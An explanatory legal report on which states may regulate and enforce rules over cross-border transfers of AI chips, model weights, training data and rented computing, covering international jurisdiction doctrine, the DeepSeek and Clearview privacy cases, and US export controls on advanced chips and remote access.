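# Jurisdiction over cross-border transfers of AI models, training data and computing power

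## What crosses the border when AI is transferred, and what is jurisdiction?

Jurisdiction is the legal authority of a state over persons, things and conduct. When artificial intelligence moves between countries, several states may claim that authority at once: the state that a chip or model leaves, the state it reaches, the state where a data centre stands, and the home state of the company involved. No treaty deals specifically with such transfers, so states apply older bodies of law, chiefly export controls, data protection, copyright, criminal law and the general rules of international law on how far one state's authority extends. Which of these laws applies depends largely on what has physically crossed the border, and AI transfers often involve less physical movement than one would expect.

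### The objects and the routes

Training a large model takes more computing power than most firms can buy outright. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) describe data centres that house tens of thousands of AI accelerators, the specialised chips used for this work, and explain that the upfront cost often leads developers to rent. This rental is called cloud computing or, more exactly, infrastructure as a service. The provider owns and houses the chips, and the customer decides what to run on them. Heim and colleagues distinguish this from services that offer a ready-made model. A chatbot user also uses a distant company's chips, but cannot train her own model on them.

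Training data is the text, images, recordings and other material that a model learns from. Much of it may be personal information or copyrighted work, which is subject to laws separate from export control.

Training an AI model produces a set of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Developers also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and a thief who takes a late checkpoint gets most of what the finished model would provide. Weights are stored as ordinary computer files. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which is called open-weight release. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell only access to the running model, through an app,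 a website or a connection to the customer's software.

| Route | What moves | What stays | Can the supplier end it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipment of chips or servers | The hardware | The factory and the designs | Hardly: the recipient has the machines |
| Rental of computing power | The customer's code and data go in; results, including newly trained weights, come out | The chips | Yes, but the customer keeps whatever it has already taken out |
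| Download of weights or data | A copy | The original | No |
| Carrying drives across the border | A drive with a copy on it | Usually the original | No |
| Online access to a model | Questions and answers | The weights and the chips | Yes, by closing the account |
| Sale of a company | Ownership, and with it control of everything the company holds | Possibly every machine, file and employee | Not alone: it needs the buyer's agreement or a state's order |

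A company can combine several transfer routes. Suppose it cannot buy advanced chips at home, so it rents them in a second country, uploads its training data, trains a model there and downloads the weights. Data and weights have crossed the border without any chips moving, and the company now owns a model that it could not have trained on its own machines.

### Why the route matters

Export control developed around things that leave a territory. A customs officer can open a crate and check the papers that travel with it, which name the goods, the destination and the buyer. Software and technical documents were harder to control this way once they could be sent electronically, but the recipient still received a copy. Someone who rents computing power uses a machine without receiving any part of it.

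For years the US government held that its export rules did not apply to selling remote access to computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs them, advised that a seller of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). BIS still did not regard cloud services as exports in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). A customer could therefore rent time on controlled chips in a third country and use them over the network without anyone shipping a card, as eeNews Europe (2026) explained. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an interim final rule that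 took effect on 19 November 2026 now requires licences for some of this business. Under the rule, chips already in a foreign data centre can need a new authorisation when the use of their capacity changes, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out, so a legal duty can arise even though nothing has moved.

WilmerHale notes that the rule does not define "remote access". The term generally means using, over a network, chips or a model that someone else keeps elsewhere, without receiving the hardware or the weights.

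How much anyone can find out about a transfer also depends on its route. An inspector who opens a crate of chips can see what is in it, but not what the buyer will do with the chips. A provider that rents out chips has billing records and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues judge that the provider could probably learn to recognise the training of a very large model from this information. It cannot tell what kind of data went into the training without direct access to the customer's code and data. A downloaded file may leave a log entry at most, and a file carried on a drive in a suitcase leaves none.

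### Three kinds of jurisdiction

Lawyers split a state's jurisdiction into three powers because different rules govern each. The standard American definitions come from the *Restatement (Fourth)* of foreign relations law, a 2018 summary by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, scholars and practitioners. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) sets them out. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law that applies to persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply law to persons or things, mainly through courts and tribunals. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel people to comply, for example by arrest, search or seizure.

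In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model called R1, and millions of people downloaded its chatbot within days. On 30 January the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered the two companies behind the service to stop processing Italian users' data. The companies had told the authority that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante's press release on the order, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), calls this answer entirely unsatisfactory.

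The companies' position on the power to prescribe was weak. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers firms outside the Union that offer goods or services to people inside it. The Garante's order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), treats it as beyond doubt that DeepSeek did so. The test does not require consent, so it did not matter that DeepSeek had never agreed to the GDPR. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* explains that international law requires a "genuine connection" between a state and what it regulates. A foreign company can create that connection without meaning to.

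The Garante's ruling that the GDPR covered DeepSeek was close to adjudication. A clearer example comes from Britain, where the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the privacy regulator, fined the American company Clearview AI £7.5 million in May 2022 for collecting images of UK residents from the web for a facial recognition database. Clearview appealed to a tribunal, the ICO then appealed to a higher one, and the judges had to decide whether the ICO had jurisdiction over the company. The higher tribunal ruled in October 2025. That December it gave Clearview permission to appeal to the Court of Appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

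A court need not apply its own state's law. Ryngaert cites a 2021 judgment in which a Dutch court of appeal assessed Shell's liability for an oil leak in Nigeria under Nigerian law. He describes scholars as quite divided over how far international law limits a court's power to hear cases. The *Restatement (Fourth)* holds that customary law sets almost no limits on this power apart from immunities, such as those that protect foreign states from being sued. Ryngaert thinks the better view leaves room for other customary limits, since a court that takes a case with hardly any link to its country may intrude on another state's affairs as much as a legislature does. In practice, someone who wants to sue a foreign AI developer is therefore limited mostly by the national law of the court she chooses.

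Borders limit enforcement more than any other part of jurisdiction. A state may use its powers of compulsion only on its own territory, unless the other state agrees, a rule that lawyers trace to the Permanent Court of International Justice's *Lotus* judgment of 1927. Italian officials therefore could not enter DeepSeek's offices in Hangzhou to enforce their order. They could act only in Italy, where the results were mixed. The app disappeared from the Italian app stores, but people who had it could go on using it and the website stayed open, as Longo reported some time after the order in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*, for the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. The Garante wrote to an association of internet providers to point out the offence. It did not demand that they block the site, because no Italian law then allowed it to do so in a privacy case, although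 such laws existed for copyright and illegal betting. Part of the obstacle was therefore Italian law, which parliament could have changed without China's agreement.

Italy's competition authority, AGCM, got further with a consumer protection case. DeepSeek offered it commitments in September 2025 and supplemented them in November, including changes to the chatbot's interface and its terms for Italian users. DeepSeek promised to report on its progress within 120 days, and the regulator warned that it might reopen the case and impose a fine of up to €10 million if DeepSeek did not make the changes, according to The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026). These pledges don't resolve any question under the GDPR, because the two cases rest on different statutes. But they suggest that a company beyond the reach of Italian officers may still negotiate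 with them, presumably because it wants Italian customers.

### May, must and can

Every transfer raises three separate questions. May a state regulate it without intruding on the authority of other states? Does a treaty or another rule of international law require the state to regulate it? Can the state enforce what it decides?

In the DeepSeek case, Italy had a good claim to jurisdiction. It also had a duty to act, since the GDPR requires each member state to maintain an authority that enforces it. China had no duty under the GDPR to help, and Italy could enforce its order only in part. For data centres, the authority, the duty and the practical ability to act often belong to different states. The host state can send inspectors into the building, but it may have no obligation or wish to do so. Another state may claim authority over the chips inside because of where they came from, and have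 detailed rules for them, but have no officers nearby. It then depends on the host's help or on pressure it can apply at home, such as a penalty against a supplier with assets in its territory.

Even if the answer to the first question is yes, other states may also have jurisdiction. Customary law has no rule that ranks competing claims, as Transnational Litigation Blog notes, and two states may lawfully regulate the same transfer in opposite ways.

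### Where the rules come from

A treaty is a written agreement that binds only the states that have joined it. Customary international law arises without a signed agreement, when states generally follow a practice and believe that the law requires it, which lawyers call *opinio juris*. Both the practice and the belief are necessary, and both are hard to prove, so scholars can still disagree about something as basic as the limits on courts. A state that holds back out of courtesy to another, or "comity", does not help to create a custom.

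Governments also make arrangements that they do not intend to be binding. A state that ignores one may annoy its partners, but it breaks no international obligation. The American Society of International Law's handbook for judges calls such arrangements "soft law", as distinct from obligatory "hard law". The Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the first AI safety summit in 2023, is soft law. So is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on lists of arms and of civilian goods with military uses. The lists take legal effect in a member state only when that state writes them into its own legislation.

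In practice, companies and their employees deal with national law, which contains nearly all the detailed rules on AI transfers, including the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The GDPR falls between national and international law, because the European Union made it under powers that the member states gave it by treaty, and it applies directly in each of them. National law can also conflict with international law. American courts try to read federal statutes consistently with international law. Where they cannot, Ryngaert explains, the statute prevails inside the United States, but the country remains answerable to other states for the breach. A US export rule can therefore be valid in US courts even if the government whose companies it restricts considers it unlawful under international law.

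### What "harmful" means

No treaty defines a harmful transfer of AI, and the laws that apply to transfers start from different ideas of harm.

Export controls mostly concern threats to security. BIS (2026) presented its November rule as a way to keep sensitive technology from uses that threaten US national security. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. If enacted, the bill would allow controls on remote access wherever it might create a "serious risk" to US security or foreign relations (Baker McKenzie, *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). On this view, a state can impose controls based on its own assessment of risk, even if no one has suffered any damage. The recipient's government may well regard the same delivery as ordinary trade, or as a contribution to its own security.

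A second idea of harm is that a recipient might use what it receives to commit crimes or build weapons that hurt people anywhere. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists scams, blackmail, cyberattacks and help with biological and chemical weapons among the malicious uses of AI. Experts from more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on the report, which surveys the evidence. Fraud and blackmail with AI-generated material are well documented, though no one has good figures on how common they are. The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons. States are more likely to agree on this kind of harm than on national security, since nearly all of them already punish fraud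 and have renounced biological and chemical weapons by treaty.

Cross-border transfers can also violate personal rights, above all privacy. The Garante's case against DeepSeek and the British case against Clearview were entirely about such violations, and neither depended on whether the technology could help an attacker or a foreign army. Bengio and colleagues leave privacy, bias and copyright out of their 2026 edition, having covered them the year before, to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capability. That is reasonable for a scientific survey, but a lawyer cannot leave out privacy, because privacy law is among the few bodies of law that regulators have actually used against a foreign AI company.

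The three ideas overlap only partly. A shipment of chips to a military laboratory may alarm a rival government without infringing anyone's privacy, and a chatbot that mishandles its users' data may not concern any defence ministry. "Harmful transfer" is a useful working label for any transfer that creates a serious risk to security, persons or rights. It has no legal force, so a state that wants to stop such a transfer has to find a law that covers the particular risk.

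## When may a state apply its law to a transfer outside its territory?

A state needs no special justification to regulate what happens in its own territory. When it regulates what foreigners do abroad, most international lawyers now expect it to show some link with the person or the conduct. They have argued for a century over how strong that link must be and who has to prove it, and the argument still starts from the Lotus case, which concerned a collision between two ships.

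### The Lotus case

On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer Lotus collided with a Turkish coal ship, the Boz-Kourt, on the high seas. The Boz-Kourt sank and eight Turks died. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities asked Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch, to give evidence, and then arrested him. A Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison. France objected that only French courts could try him for what he had done aboard a French ship, and the two governments agreed to put the dispute to the predecessor of the International Court of Justice.

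In *The Case of the S.S. Lotus* (1927), France argued before the Permanent Court of International Justice that Turkey had to point to a rule of international law that gave it jurisdiction. Turkey answered that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it. The majority agreed with Turkey, holding that states have "a wide measure of discretion" to apply their laws to persons, property and acts abroad, except where a specific rule prohibits it. For enforcement, the court applied the opposite presumption. Unless custom or a treaty permits it, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". Turkey had respected that limit, since it arrested the French officer, Demons, in its own port.

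The judges also had a narrower reason. The deaths occurred on a Turkish ship, which they treated like Turkish territory for this purpose, and courts in many countries already regarded an offence as committed in their own territory if it took effect there. This reason would have been enough to decide the case without any general statement about the freedom of states.

Few lawyers now accept the general statement in its literal sense, which would allow every state to regulate every transfer of AI in the world unless a rule prohibited it. *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace*, a report by European and Chinese legal experts (Van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues, 2024), rejects complete freedom as the starting point for laws that reach abroad. It notes that governments usually cite a legal basis when they extend their laws beyond their borders, and that other governments object when a claim goes too far.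 Serdy (2026) defends the judgment, but on the narrower ground. He thinks critics attack the court for propositions it never endorsed, and he too describes the modern law as a limited set of situations in which a state may regulate events abroad.

The two readings differ on which state has to make the argument. Under the old reading, Malaysia would have to find a rule that forbids the United States to regulate a sale between two Malaysian companies, whereas under the modern reading the United States must show its connection to the sale.

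### The genuine connection

The modern test, set out in section 407 of the *Restatement (Fourth)*, is that a state may make law on a matter if it has a "genuine connection" with it. The *Restatement* is an American account of international law and binds no government, but the idea is older and more widespread. *Jurisdiction Unbound* (Krisch, 2022) traces it to a 1964 lecture by F. A. Mann, who proposed asking how close, substantial and direct a state's contact with the facts is. In 2006 the secretariat of the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works on codifying international law, also saw a "connecting link" as common to the recognised grounds for regulating abroad. According to Krisch, the *Restatement* goes further by turning that common element into a general rule.

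Transnational Litigation Blog lists six traditional bases for connecting a state to the conduct it regulates: territory, effects, nationality, passive personality, protection of the state and universality. Van Benthem and colleagues list five and discuss effects separately, which reflects continuing disagreement over that basis.

Three hypothetical transfers illustrate how far each basis for jurisdiction extends. An engineer working in France copies an American company's model weights to a server in Malaysia without permission. A Chinese company rents computing power in a Malaysian data centre. A Malaysian trader resells an American chip to a buyer in China.

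### Territory and effects

Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct that begins, continues or ends on its territory. France can regulate the upload because the engineer acted there, and Malaysia can because the file arrived there. Malaysia can also regulate the chip rental because the chips are there, as can China, where the customer sends its data from and receives the finished weights. Both states can regulate the resale because the chip leaves Malaysia and enters China. The United States has no obvious territorial claim over any of these transfers, although American companies developed both the model and the chip.

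Cloud computing makes it harder to locate an activity, because a provider can divide one job among servers in several countries. A user can also pick a server in a country with lenient laws. Van Benthem and colleagues see states relying more on where the results of data processing appear than on where the processing happens. They add that the country where a server stands may have little interest in what the server is used for. This is more plausible for a server that stores a website than for a data centre full of AI chips.

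States have also accepted some very slight territorial links. Krisch describes the American prosecution of officials connected with FIFA, the world football federation, for taking bribes. Most of the defendants were from Latin America and the Caribbean and had made their arrangements mainly outside the United States. But payments had gone through American banks, and people had carried bribery cheques through New York airports. Neither Switzerland, where FIFA has its seat, nor the defendants' home countries seem to have protested, and many of the accused were extradited. By the same logic, the United States gains a territorial link to the chip resale if the buyer pays through an American bank. It is less clear whether that link would justify a rule about the chip, because the FIFA prosecutors charged offences such as wire fraud, in which the payment is part of the crime.

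The effects principle allows a state to regulate foreign conduct that has a substantial effect on its territory, even if no part of the conduct takes place there. The principle developed in competition law, where a price-fixing agreement between foreign companies can raise prices in the regulating state. The US Supreme Court applies the main American antitrust statute to foreign conduct that was "meant to produce and did in fact produce" a substantial effect in the United States.

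There is less agreement outside economic law, and nobody has settled how large an effect must be. In 2019, the Court of Justice of the European Union took a broad view of such effects in a case about whether Google had to remove certain search results worldwide. It held that existing EU law did not require this, but that the Union's legislators could require it because a link visible outside the Union could have "immediate and substantial effects" on a person inside it.

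A transfer of AI rarely has effects that immediate. If someone runs the stolen model in Malaysia to defraud people in Germany, Germany can certainly punish the fraud and might claim authority over the upload that made it possible. Before any fraud occurs, there is only a risk. Li (2022) argues in *Reconceiving Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* that a risk is not enough and that the effect must occur. By that standard, the rental and the resale will seldom qualify, because any damage comes later and depends on someone else's decisions. But van Benthem and colleagues note that, in practice, some states apply their law to effects that someone intended but did not bring about.

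### Nationality, victims and state security

A state may also regulate its own nationals and residents wherever they are. The American law against foreign bribery, for example, covers companies that are organised under US law or have their principal place of business in the United States. This is the safest legal basis for American control over computing power abroad. If an American company runs the Malaysian data centre, the United States may tell it whom to serve. It may likewise regulate the engineer or the trader if either is American.

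The United States has a weaker basis for applying its law when a local company owns the data centre, even if that company has an American parent. It has extended export controls to foreign subsidiaries under American control, and the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, protested in 1982. Some states now treat doing business in their market as a sufficient tie, regardless of ownership. Krisch cites Britain's Modern Slavery Act, which requires disclosures from any company above a certain size that does part of its business in the United Kingdom, wherever it is incorporated. A state could presumably draft a reporting duty for cloud providers in the same way.

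Under the passive personality principle, a state may punish certain conduct abroad because it harms the state's nationals, as the United States does for killings of Americans. Governments widely accept this basis for terrorist offences. Its reach beyond these is unsettled, and the judges in the Lotus case expressly left the question open. The American developer is a victim of the upload, but extending the principle from murder to a company's commercial loss would be a considerable step. The rental and the resale have no victim at the time they take place.

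The protective principle lets a state apply its law to foreigners' conduct abroad that is directed against its security or a few other fundamental interests. Espionage and counterfeiting are the standard examples. If an engineer took model weights of military value and uploaded them for a foreign intelligence service, the upload would come close to espionage. A company that rents chips to train a translation model does not threaten the state's security. The resale of a chip to a weapons laboratory is harder to classify, and much of the legal defence of American chip controls depends on cases like it.

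Under universal jurisdiction, a state can prosecute a crime it has no link to, but only for a short list of crimes that includes piracy, slavery, genocide and torture. Transferring AI is not on that list. Someone who knowingly supplied a model for use in genocide might still be tried, but as an accomplice to genocide rather than for the transfer itself.

### Does a chip have a nationality?

Suppose the Malaysian trader is not American, does no business with Americans and takes payment through a Malaysian bank. The United States may still claim authority over the resale because the chip came from the United States. Under its foreign direct product rule, it also claims authority over some chips that never entered the country, because their makers used American technology, software or equipment. Both claims rest on origin, either of the item or of the means used to make it.

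Origin is not one of the traditional bases for jurisdiction. Li compares the American position to a claim that goods have a nationality, so that a chip stays under American law abroad much as an American citizen does. The European Community rejected that idea in 1982, during a dispute over exports to the Soviet Union, saying that "[g]oods and technologies do not have any nationality". Li agrees, as do most scholars who have written on the question. A person's nationality rests on allegiance and on mutual rights and duties, which a chip cannot have. Lawyers make exceptions for ships, aircraft and spacecraft, but not for ordinary industrial goods.

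A defender of the American rules must therefore rely on another justification, and the strongest is state security. Advanced chips can help a rival train models for weapons or cyberattacks, and regulation cannot undo this once the rival has such a model. Controlling the first sale also achieves little if the buyer is free to pass the chip on the next day. Such arguments have had some success in American courts. In *United States v Evans* (1987), a federal court in New York relied on both the protective principle and the effects principle.

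Li accepts that states have a legitimate interest in what happens to sensitive goods after export, but he limits the protective principle to direct threats, such as the diversion of ingredients for weapons of mass destruction to terrorists planning an imminent attack. He thinks the effects principle adds little, because a resale between two foreigners hardly ever has a tangible effect in the country that first exported the goods. By this standard, the United States could forbid a few especially dangerous resales, but not all sales to a country.

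One can object that Li's standard suits only goods whose danger is clear when they are transferred. The same chip can train a weapons model or a translation model, and a state that waits for a direct threat may learn of it too late to prevent harm. But this uncertainty also weakens the state's case for applying its law, since it's hard to call a sale a direct threat when nobody knows what the buyer will do.

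Li finds the argument from evasion more convincing. If an American exporter sends goods to Germany for brief storage on the way to Iran, the whole journey is one export from the United States, and American jurisdiction covers all of it. The same holds if the exporter and a German buyer agree in advance that the buyer will forward the goods, but not if the buyer decides to resell only later, without the exporter's knowledge. For the Malaysian trader, much therefore depends on what the parties had planned when the chip left the United States. This argument cannot support the foreign direct product rule, because a chip made in Taiwan and sold straight to Malaysia was never exported from the United States.

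Karl Meessen, a German lawyer who analysed the 1982 dispute, allowed the exporting state more power. Li reports his view that a state may regulate sales between foreign countries if the goods came from its territory or were produced under its licence. This would cover the resold American chip, and probably a chip made abroad from licensed American designs. It is much harder to apply to a chip whose only American connection is the factory's equipment.

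The defender can also argue that if "genuine connection" is a general rule, as the *Restatement* has it, a state might satisfy it without fitting any of the six bases, for example by contributing decisive technology. Recent practice gives this some support. China has opposed unilateral American measures against its companies, yet its own Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, also covers reexports. European governments have mostly stopped protesting against American reexport controls. Neither fact proves a new custom, because it is unclear whether these states acted out of legal belief. Li finds it hard to tell whether China's objections express a legal view, and European governments may have stopped protesting only because it seemed pointless. On balance, a state has a respectable though disputed claim to regulate the resale of goods it once exported, and a considerably weaker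 claim to regulate foreign goods made with its tools.

European states themselves rely on buyers' promises. Germany, for instance, asks foreign buyers of certain goods to declare that they will not reexport them without its approval. Li reports Ryngaert's view that a company may bind itself to another state's rules in this way, since its home state can always forbid such promises. Li doubts that a private buyer can extend a foreign government's authority by signing a declaration. Even if Li is right, the promise is useful to the exporting state, which can refuse further licences to a buyer who breaks it.

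### Overlapping claims and restraint

Since each basis rests on a different link, several states can validly claim jurisdiction over the same transfer. In the Lotus case, for example, Turkey never denied that France could prosecute Demons, and argued only that Turkey could too.

States can agree to narrow such overlaps. Treaties of 1952, 1958 and 1982 reversed the outcome of the Lotus case for later collisions. Only the state whose flag the accused's ship flies, or the accused's own state, may now prosecute. Where no treaty rule applies, the overlap remains. After Italian marines on an Italian merchant ship shot two Indian fishermen, an arbitral tribunal held in 2020 that the collision rule did not cover the shooting and that India and Italy both had jurisdiction, as Serdy recounts. No treaty divides authority over AI transfers in this way, so French law could require the engineer to have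 the stolen file deleted while Malaysian law required the data centre to keep it as evidence.

American courts once tried to manage these overlaps by weighing interests. In *Timberlane*, an antitrust case from the 1970s, a federal appeals court asked whether the links to the United States were strong enough, compared with links to other nations, to justify applying American law. The *Restatement (Third)* of 1987 presented this weighing as a duty under international law, known as reasonableness. The *Restatement (Fourth)* withdrew that claim for lack of support in what states do and believe, and treats such restraint as comity rather than a duty.

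Krisch finds the change plausible because many courts see no reason to hold back once they have found a basis for jurisdiction. Ryngaert still regards reasonableness as a general principle of international law, although practice is uneven. On his view, Malaysia could argue that the United States breaks international law when it ignores Malaysia's stronger interest in a data centre on Malaysian soil, whereas on the *Restatement*'s view Malaysia could complain only of discourtesy.

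Domestic law often restrains states more than international law does. American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. Opposition from other governments can also restrain a state. Krisch concludes that other governments more readily tolerate a rule with a weak link to the state imposing it when the rule follows an international standard or demands little, and resist it when it undercuts an important policy of their own. They would probably object less to a rule that made data centres abroad report on their largest customers than to one that threatened the operators with prison.

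### Why enforcement stops at the border

None of this gives a state the right to send its officers abroad. If Demons had sailed home to France, Turkey could still have applied its law to him, but it could not have sent officers there to arrest him. Van Benthem and colleagues confirm that this limit still holds unless the other state consents.

For chips, the question of jurisdiction arises when an exporting state wants to check where they have gone. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) posts officers abroad to inspect how foreign buyers use controlled goods. Li points out that the host government must agree to these inspections as well as the buyer, because a private company cannot waive its government's exclusive right to enforce the law on its territory. The United States reached an understanding with China on such visits in 2004, and German rules allow the authorities to grant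 an export licence only if the importing state consents to inspections.

A state that cannot inspect a company's premises abroad can still act against the company from its own territory. If a foreign company or its government prevents an inspection, the United States may put the company on its Unverified List, which makes further American exports harder to obtain. The Chinese telecommunications manufacturer ZTE pleaded guilty to American charges over the reexport of controlled equipment to Iran and paid more than $1 billion in a settlement. The United States could enforce its law without seizing anything in China because ZTE depended on American parts and the authorities could cut off its supply.

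The place of enforcement is less certain when officers use a network. Police in one country might copy stolen weights from a server in another without travelling there. Krisch sees practice moving away from the view that data belong to the place where the server is located, though states still disagree about this.

### Has territory lost its hold?

Krisch makes a broader argument from cases like ZTE's. Looking at football, finance, ports, human rights and data, he finds that states still justify their rules by territory and nationality, but have stretched both so far that they limit very little. A ship that calls at a European port may have to report its carbon emissions for the voyage that brought it there. Foreign banks that use American accounts often expose themselves to American sanctions law. Krisch calls this "unbound" jurisdiction, in which many states have valid claims over the same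 company, and those whose markets the company cannot do without prevail. In practice, these are mostly the United States and the European Union. He regards this as a way of governing the world economy, and worries that weaker states lose control of their own policies.

Most textbooks still support the traditional view. Krisch himself quotes Vaughan Lowe, for whom "the basic principle is that jurisdiction is territorial", and van Benthem and colleagues conclude that cyberspace has not fundamentally changed the rules. Some of Krisch's own examples also support this view. Australia once required all ships passing through the Torres Strait to take a pilot, but after protests it had to limit the rule to ships bound for its ports. When the European Union charged foreign airlines for emissions over the whole length of flights to and from Europe, more than twenty states objected and it suspended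 the measure. Krisch replies that the protesting governments were vague about which legal principle the Union had broken. Still, governments that cite a port or a bank account to justify a rule evidently think they need a territorial link. Krisch also warns that his examples may not be representative, because he took them from business regulation, where he expected the pressure on territorial limits to be strongest.

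For AI, the two views differ mainly over companies with some connection to the regulating state. A Malaysian data-centre operator that sells to American customers is much like the banks and shipping lines Krisch discusses, and on his account the United States could attach conditions to the operator's business elsewhere. A traditional lawyer would want a closer link between those customers and the conduct at issue. Krisch and the traditional lawyer would agree more readily about a Malaysian trader who has no dealings with the United States, since even Krisch finds very little acceptance of rules for people with no concrete connection to the state making them.

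## How far does United States law follow chips and rented computing abroad?

A Malaysian trader who resells an American chip may need a US licence even if he has no dealings with the United States. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers, control civilian goods, software and technology with possible military uses. The regulations apply to the item itself, so every later owner must also comply.

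### How a chip comes under the EAR

Anything physically in the United States is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), including foreign goods that are only passing through, and so is anything of American origin, wherever it is and however often it has changed hands. Under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign-made product with American parts is also subject to the EAR if the controlled parts exceed a minimum share of its value, usually 25 per cent, or 10 per cent for a few destinations such as Iran. For most destinations, a German machine worth $100,000 would be covered if it contained $30,000 of controlled American parts, but not if it contained $20,000. The foreign direct product rule can cover foreign goods with no American parts.

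A company in Malaysia might install a chip that was designed in California and made in Taiwan. Sending the design files from California to the Taiwanese factory is an export of technology. The chip is a Taiwanese product that may never enter the United States and has few if any American parts, but it comes under the EAR through the advanced computing version of the foreign direct product rule, in section 734.9(h). That version covers a high-performance chip if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if an essential piece of the factory's equipment is itself the product of such technology. The Californian chip meets the first condition and almost certainly the second. A chip designed in Taipei and made on the same production line would usually meet the second, so moving the design work abroad is not enough on its own to avoid the EAR.

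From October 2023, section 734.9(h) covered chips bound for a list of countries, and chips for companies headquartered in certain countries, wherever the chips were going. BIS extended it to all destinations, including Malaysia, in January 2025 through the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The AI Diffusion Rule would also have required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere, and it contained a control on model weights. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. But BIS kept the worldwide scope of section 734.9(h), as Morrison Foerster point out. Without that scope, a Taiwanese-made chip sold to a Malaysian company would generally fall outside the EAR, and BIS would have no basis for regulating what the company did with it.

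### When a chip needs a licence

Most items subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) can go to most countries without a licence. Whether a licence is needed depends on the item, its destination, the recipient and the intended use.

For AI chips, BIS starts from total processing performance (TPP), a measure that it introduced in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The formula is:

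TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform each second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is most of what a neural network does. The formula doubles the figure because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers the chip works with.

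Manufacturers' published speeds already include the doubling, so a chip's TPP is its published speed multiplied by the bit length. Nvidia rates its H100, a widely used data-centre chip, at about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The chip runs at half that speed on 16-bit numbers, so the result is practically the same. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros, but BIS does not count these. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the most tightly controlled class, and the H100 has more than three times that.

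Before November 2026, such a chip needed a licence to go to any buyer in about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). It also needed one to go anywhere in the world if the company receiving it, or that company's ultimate parent, had its headquarters in Macau or in the EAR's Country Group D:5. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) explains that this group consists of the 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Malaysia was not among the 40 countries, so a Malaysian company could install the Californian chip without a licence, leaving aside the Diffusion Rule, which BIS did not enforce. It was less clear whether the company could then rent the chip to a Chinese customer.

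### The old position on renting

In January 2009 BIS advised that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The advice covered only the computing itself, so a provider that let a foreign customer download controlled software was still exporting the software.

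The advice mattered much more once Chinese companies could no longer buy the best chips. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026), and companies built data centres there to serve Chinese customers.

BIS now says that some of this business was already illegal. Since October 2023, section 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR has required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Many companies took this to mean chips delivered to such an entity. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS writes in the preamble to its November 2026 rule that the control "is not, and has never been limited only to" such deliveries. BIS also counts chips as "for" a Chinese company if the company buys them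 for installation elsewhere or remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises companies that have broken the rule under this interpretation to report themselves.

The claim about buyers is plausible, since a person who buys a machine and has it delivered to someone else's premises is still the buyer. The claim about remote users is much harder to accept. The 2023 wording did not mention rented computing, and BIS's published advice at the time was that renting was not an export. National Law Review mocks the idea that the prohibition had been there all along without anyone noticing, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's account of past deployments contestable. If BIS tried to fine a company over a contract from 2024, the company would have a good case that it lacked fair notice of the rule.

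### The November 2026 rule

BIS's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), explicitly applies to rented computing. As an interim final rule, it took effect on publication, on 19 November 2026, while BIS was still collecting comments that might lead to changes. Following an executive order, the text uses "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence".

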